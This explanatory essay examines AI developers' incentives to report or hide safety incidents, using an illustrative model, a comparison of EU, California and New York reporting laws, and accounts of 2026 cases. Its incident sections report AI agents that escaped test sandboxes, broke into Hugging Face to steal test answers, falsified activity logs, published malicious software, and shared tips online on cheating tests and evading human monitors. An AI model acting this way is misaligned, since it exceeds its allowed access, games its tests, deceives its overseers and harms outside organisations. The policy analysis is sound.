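Fifteen days passed between the two announcements. Any mathematician who spent them on a problem without knowing that OpenAI had already solved it was in much the same position as an honest miner whose block is about to go stale. Someone with a nearly finished proof of the same result could have lost priority on October 6. To tell whether the release displaced a particular person's work, we would need dated drafts from both sides. The number of manuscripts alone isn't enough, because perhaps nobody else was close to solving some of the problems.

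Even if the release did displace other work, the delay doesn't look like selfish mining. A selfish miner depends on keeping its branch secret, whereas OpenAI told mathematicians that it had unpublished results and was seeking advice on how to publish them. AGMAI, the independent group named in OpenAI's September announcement, consists of nine mathematicians who accept no payment for this work. *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, by one of its members (Hairer, 2026), traces the group's origin to OpenAI's response to a public statement about AI in mathematics.

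Waiting also put OpenAI's priority at risk, because another company or a mathematician might have published first. In the model of Banerjee and colleagues, someone who has solved the last step of a problem gains nothing by withholding the solution, because no further reward is left to pursue in secret. A developer interested only in credit would have released each complete solution as soon as it had checked the proof.

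Researchers have a stronger reason to keep partial progress secret, because the person who completes a famous proof gets far more credit than those who solved the earlier steps. Akcigit and Liu recount that Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years, publishing an old paper every six months so that colleagues wouldn't guess what he was doing. When referees found a mistake in his first proof, he refused to make it public in case someone else used his ideas to finish it. Wiles had only a tiny share of the world's mathematical ability, but he still had reason to withhold his partial results because nearly all the credit was reserved for the final step.

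## Does a larger developer gain more by hiding incidents?

There is no reward for being the first to report an accident. The developer that reports it bears the embarrassment, and its competitors get much of the benefit. In one respect a larger developer has more reason to report, because it loses more when accidents turn customers or governments against the whole industry. But it may also find an accident easier to hide. Either effect can be stronger depending on the rules of the reporting scheme, so those rules help determine whether large or small developers stay silent.

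### A model of the decision to report

The following model is only an illustration and doesn't come from the literature. A developer has had an incident that nobody outside the company knows about, and it must decide whether to tell a shared body. Its choice depends on these quantities:

- *s*, the developer's share of the industry
- *B*, the value of the lesson to all developers together
- *c*, the private cost of reporting, such as bad publicity and lawsuits
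- δ, the weight the developer puts on rivals' gains, so that each unit a rival gains counts as a loss of δ
- *q*(1 − *s*), the chance that others expose the incident if the developer conceals it
- *F*, the penalty for concealment, including damage to the developer's reputation.

The developer reports if

*sB* − *c* − δ(1 − *s*)*B* + *q*(1 − *s*)*F* > 0.

The first term is the developer's own part of the benefit. The developer already knows the lesson, but it gains if other companies avoid accidents that would drive customers away from the whole industry or bring stricter rules. The third term is its dislike of helping rivals, and the last is the expected penalty it avoids by reporting. The whole expression is the negative of *G(s)*, the gain from withholding defined at the start.

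Setting it to zero gives the share at which the decision switches:

*s\** = (*c* + δ*B* − *qF*) / [(1 + δ)*B* − *qF*].

If the denominator is positive, developers above *s\** report and those below it withhold. If it is negative, the reverse is true. The table shows the net gain from reporting in two invented schemes, both with *c* = 4, δ = 0.2 and *q* = 0.5.

| Developer's share | Valuable lesson, small penalty (*B* = 10, *F* = 4) | Minor lesson, large penalty (*B* = 2, *F* = 12) |
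|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.0 | +1.2 |
| 25% | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 40% | 0 | +0.2 |
| 50% | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| 75% | +3.5 | −1.1 |

When the lesson from an incident is valuable, developers with a share above 40% report it. When the lesson is minor, the effect of size is reversed, and developers withhold the incident only above 44%. The minor-lesson result fits reading (c) of the original question, that developers start to gain by withholding at some size other than one third. The valuable-lesson result contradicts all three readings, because small developers gain by hiding the incident and large ones lose.

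The expression changes at a constant rate as *s* grows, so the two extremes determine the pattern. A tiny developer reports if the expected penalty, *qF*, exceeds *c* + δ*B*. A developer that made up the whole industry would have no rivals and nobody to expose it, so it would report only if the lesson was worth more than the cost.

| | Lesson worth more than it costs to report (*B* > *c*) | Lesson worth less (*B* < *c*) |
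|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty above *c* + δ*B* | Everyone reports | Small developers report, large ones withhold |
| Expected penalty below *c* + δ*B* | Large developers report, small ones withhold | Everyone withholds |

Two of the four combinations have no size threshold. Whoever sets the penalty can move or remove a threshold. In the first scheme, raising *F* from 4 to 8 lowers the threshold from 40% to 25%, and raising it to 12 makes reporting worthwhile for developers of every size.

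### Large members and shared lessons

The first scheme follows a pattern that the economist Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson asked who provides a good that benefits every member of a group, including those who contribute nothing. A member will provide it alone if its own part of the benefit exceeds the whole cost, which here means *sB* > *c*. With *B* = 10 and *c* = 4, that requires a share above 40%. (The first scheme gives exactly the same figure because the dislike of helping rivals and the fear of exposure happen to cancel out.)

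Olson concluded that large members of a group tend to carry a disproportionate share of the burden of providing a collective good, and that the group as a whole gets too little of it. Suppose four developers each have a quarter of the industry, and a report would be worth 10 to them together but would cost the developer that files it 4. None of them would file it, because each would receive only 2.5 of the benefit.

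Companies face a similar choice about sharing information on cyberattacks. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models firms that spend money on security and can tell one another what they learn. Sharing lets each firm reach the same level of security for less money, so all of them can gain. But a firm does better still if it uses the others' information and withholds its own. Without a further incentive, the firms stop sharing and spend too little on security.

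Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) found in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* that the benefits of sharing grow with a firm's size, which agrees with Olson. Sharing is also more valuable in their model when firms sell closer substitutes. The illustrative model suggests the opposite, because fiercer competition would presumably raise δ. The results differ because Gal-Or and Ghose assume that better security raises demand and eases price competition. The same would apply to AI developers if an accident at one company put customers off AI in general. If customers instead moved to a competitor with a cleaner record, each developer would have more reason to withhold its lessons.

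Neither of these studies gives large firms a reason to hide more than small ones. The illustrative model gives them one only because it assumes that exposure becomes less likely as a developer grows. If the chance of exposure were *q* for everyone, the second scheme would have no threshold, and developers of every size would report. The first scheme's threshold would fall to exactly one third, by coincidence, and small developers would still be the ones that withheld.

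Either assumption is defensible. A dominant developer has fewer rivals to notice its accidents, and its evaluators may depend on it. But it also has more employees who might talk, runs more AI agents that might leave traces, and attracts more journalists.

### What developers must report

The penalty depends on the law. The European Union, California and New York have adopted reporting rules, though New York's don't take effect until January 1, 2027.

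| | What developers must report | To whom | First report due | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
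| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | The state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU's AI Act itself only requires reports "without undue delay." The specific deadlines come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), which developers can sign to show how they will comply. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarizes the rules. The European Commission has been able to fine developers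 of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. (Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers a separate duty to report incidents involving high-risk AI systems.)

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, defined as those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Every frontier developer must report, but the civil penalty applies only to large ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just above that line, the maximum fine for a violation equals about 0.2% of its annual revenue.

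New York's legislature copied the same revenue threshold, and its final amendment lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states require very little detail in incident reports. A New York report needs only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI. Davis Polk notes that New York may accept compliance with federal reporting standards instead.

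The American laws therefore do have a size threshold, but it is based on revenue rather than share of the industry, and it determines which developers can be fined for not reporting incidents. In the EU, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so it grows with the company once turnover passes €500 million.

A fine that grows with size can produce two thresholds instead of one. Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty in the second scheme is 40*s* instead of 12. Only developers with shares between about 25% and 87% then report. Smaller developers withhold because their fines are small, and larger ones because nobody is likely to expose them.

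Voluntary agreements add little to the penalty for hiding incidents. The members of the Frontier Model Forum have announced no deadlines or penalties for their agreement to share safety information. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the call sets no deadlines either, and that Google and Meta did not sign it.

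### A break-in that no American law covered

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. AI agents built on the models found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why OpenAI may have had no duty to report this under American law.

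California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. These laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

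Arnold and Llerena doubted that the break-in met all parts of the fourth category. In July, they noted that nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the higher risk of catastrophe would be the hardest part to establish, since nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. A state official told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

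METR's later investigation found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the case that they deceived their developer, but it doesn't settle whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. It also illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main criticism, that investigators may need the details an incident report is supposed to provide before they can decide whether the incident meets the definition.

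For incidents outside these definitions, the legal part of *F* is zero, and a developer risks only its reputation and the anger of politicians. OpenAI opposed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was asking the state to strengthen SB 53. A developer that already discloses incidents has a selfish reason to want a stronger law, because a legal duty to disclose would put the same burdens on competitors that stay silent.

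### How the incidents of 2026 became public

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to reveal the July attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intruder that had carried out many thousands of actions without human direction. The company had used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, but it did not know which model was responsible for the attack.

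OpenAI did not know either. It contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI, according to a timeline in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help canceling some Hugging Face passwords and keys that its own investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled them, and OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on July 21.

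The announcement led Anthropic to begin a review of its own test runs on July 23. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, about one in 23,500, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest of the six dated from April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, had left a connection open.

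The most serious case involved several hundred rows of data from a real company whose website shared a name with a fictional target. In the second, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded the system was real. Anthropic told the three organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30.

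Meta's case became public through a leak. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing unnamed sources, that the model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026) and promised a full account once it finished investigating. Irregular had worked on this test too. The News reported that Irregular told Reuters the cause was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

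An earlier OpenAI incident took longer to emerge. Starting in May, agents posted more than 15,000 edits on a little-used German wiki for programmers, where they exchanged tips on cheating in tests and avoiding human monitors. The Nightingale collective, a group of outside researchers, found the posts in late August while searching the web for signs of uncontrolled agents. Seetharaman and Satter reported the incident on September 4 in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. According to the article's sources, OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack.

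OpenAI then confirmed the incident. It described the wiki posts as misalignment, meaning behavior that people didn't intend, and argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. The Next Web considers this a fair point, because the posts don't clearly fit any category in the EU's code. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers soon found more websites where agents apparently built by OpenAI had acted without permission. On September 16, the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary reporting policy, along with reports on six further cases from the previous six months.

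| Incident | Who made it public | What the developer knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Not that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| Claude models break into three organizations | Anthropic | Had identified the incidents six days earlier |
| Meta model breaks into a company | Journalists, from unnamed sources | Was already investigating |
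| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Outside researchers and journalists | Had known for weeks, according to sources |
| Six further OpenAI cases | OpenAI | Had observed them over the previous six months |

These cases suggest that one developer's disclosure can help another. Without OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic might not have searched its records when it did, and the open connection in Irregular's tests could have remained. Irregular worked for at least two of the developers, so one mistake in its setup affected both, and a prompt report from either could have protected the other.

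OpenAI's two incidents don't support the idea that size determines who hides an incident. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility for one and kept quiet about the other in the same summer, when its share of the industry can hardly have changed. The incidents differed in visibility. Hugging Face had already published its findings and told the police, and it held thousands of records that could identify the attacker. The wiki posts had attracted little attention outside the site. In the first invented scheme, too, a developer with the same 30% share would hide an incident at *q* = 0.5 but report it if *q* were above about 0.86.

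Visibility may be only part of the explanation, since OpenAI said it had handled the Hugging Face attack under its ordinary procedures for security breaches. The sample also includes only large companies and only incidents that somebody eventually revealed, so it can't show whether smaller developers hide more or how many incidents remain unknown.

A developer can also withhold an incident from the public but still report it to an official body, and the wiki case may be an example. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but wouldn't say when it arrived (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). If OpenAI filed the report before the news broke, the confidential scheme worked as intended, even though the public and other developers learned nothing from it. If OpenAI filed it afterward, the incident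 was already public when the Commission received the report.

### What outsiders can discover

In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing the break-ins, but argues that nobody outside these companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened. This fits the Anthropic incidents well. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, so Anthropic could probably have kept the incidents hidden.

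The argument fits the other cases less well. Hugging Face detected its intruder on its own, and the Nightingale collective found the wiki posts because the agents had written them on a public website. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. Outsiders could not see the cause, including what OpenAI had asked its agents to do, how it had confined them and when it noticed the problem. An accident that stays entirely on a company's own computers may leave nothing for outsiders to find.

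Outside investigators can fill some of these gaps, but only under conditions the developer sets. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examine the Hugging Face attack. According to Mission Local, their review covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Nolan adds that the review left out a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13.

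Companies give evaluators access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side," as Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, put it in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. This is the best available support for assuming that exposure becomes less likely as a developer grows, because an evaluator loses more by offending a company whose models everyone wants to study. But the incidents in the table were exposed by a victim, company insiders and a small group of volunteers, not by evaluators. Of these, only the insiders depended on the developer for access.

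SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report certain dangers to the authorities, if those employees work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Apart from violations of SB 53 itself, the protection covers only dangers that could lead to a catastrophe. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that outside evaluators receive no protection. An employee who told a journalist about something like the German wiki would probably have to rely on other laws.

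A developer can also avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. California's 15-day limit starts when the developer discovers an incident, and no American law required Anthropic to search its 141,006 test runs. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment with no minimum standard, companies have a reason to assess risks less carefully or not at all. The EU's code partly addresses this problem by requiring signatories to watch for incidents in news reports, research papers and databases, and to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them.

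### Making reports cheaper

Developers of self-driving cars have faced these incentives for longer. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, interviewed 12 employees of such companies who worked with crash and near-crash data. The interviewees saw safety knowledge as a private competitive edge for their companies rather than something to share for the public good. They also said the data was expensive to prepare and that sharing it was political, even between teams at the same company.

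In the model, the first attitude corresponds to a high δ and the expense to a high *c*. Increasing δ from 0.2 to 0.5 in the first scheme would raise the threshold from 40% to 54%, so even a fairly dominant developer would withhold. Twelve interviews can show that these motives exist, but not how strong they are or whether they vary with company size.

A reporting scheme can make reporting less harmful to developers by keeping reports confidential and promising not to punish those who file them. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and developers submit them confidentially through the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, part of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). From 2027, Cal OES must publish yearly summaries without identifying details. The European Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but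 act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

OpenAI's experience suggests why developers might want firmer guarantees. After it accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, 15 states demanded that it preserve evidence. California's attorney general opened an investigation and sued the company in November, according to the Los Angeles Times. Some of this would probably have happened anyway once investigators traced the attack. But a developer with an undetected incident could reasonably conclude that disclosing it would invite similar legal action.

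The Aviation Safety Reporting System shows how a scheme can offer such guarantees. The FAA tried to collect reports itself in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the next year. It removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA also offers limited immunity for prompt reports, except those involving crimes or accidents.

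The same approach could change the results of both invented schemes. Cutting the cost of reporting from 4 to 2 lowers the first scheme's threshold from 40% to 20%. In the second, it removes the threshold, and every developer with at least one rival reports. The penalty for concealment would still be needed, because small developers in the second scheme report only to avoid being exposed.

Aviation incident reporting has two advantages that AI lacks. Reports come from individual pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, who can file without their employer's approval, so a company's size and commercial interests matter less. There are also so many potential reporters that removing a name usually protects the person who filed. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a description of an unusual incident could identify its source even without a name. A confidential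 reporting body might therefore have to share only the technical lesson, such as a warning to check test environments for open internet connections, without describing the incident.
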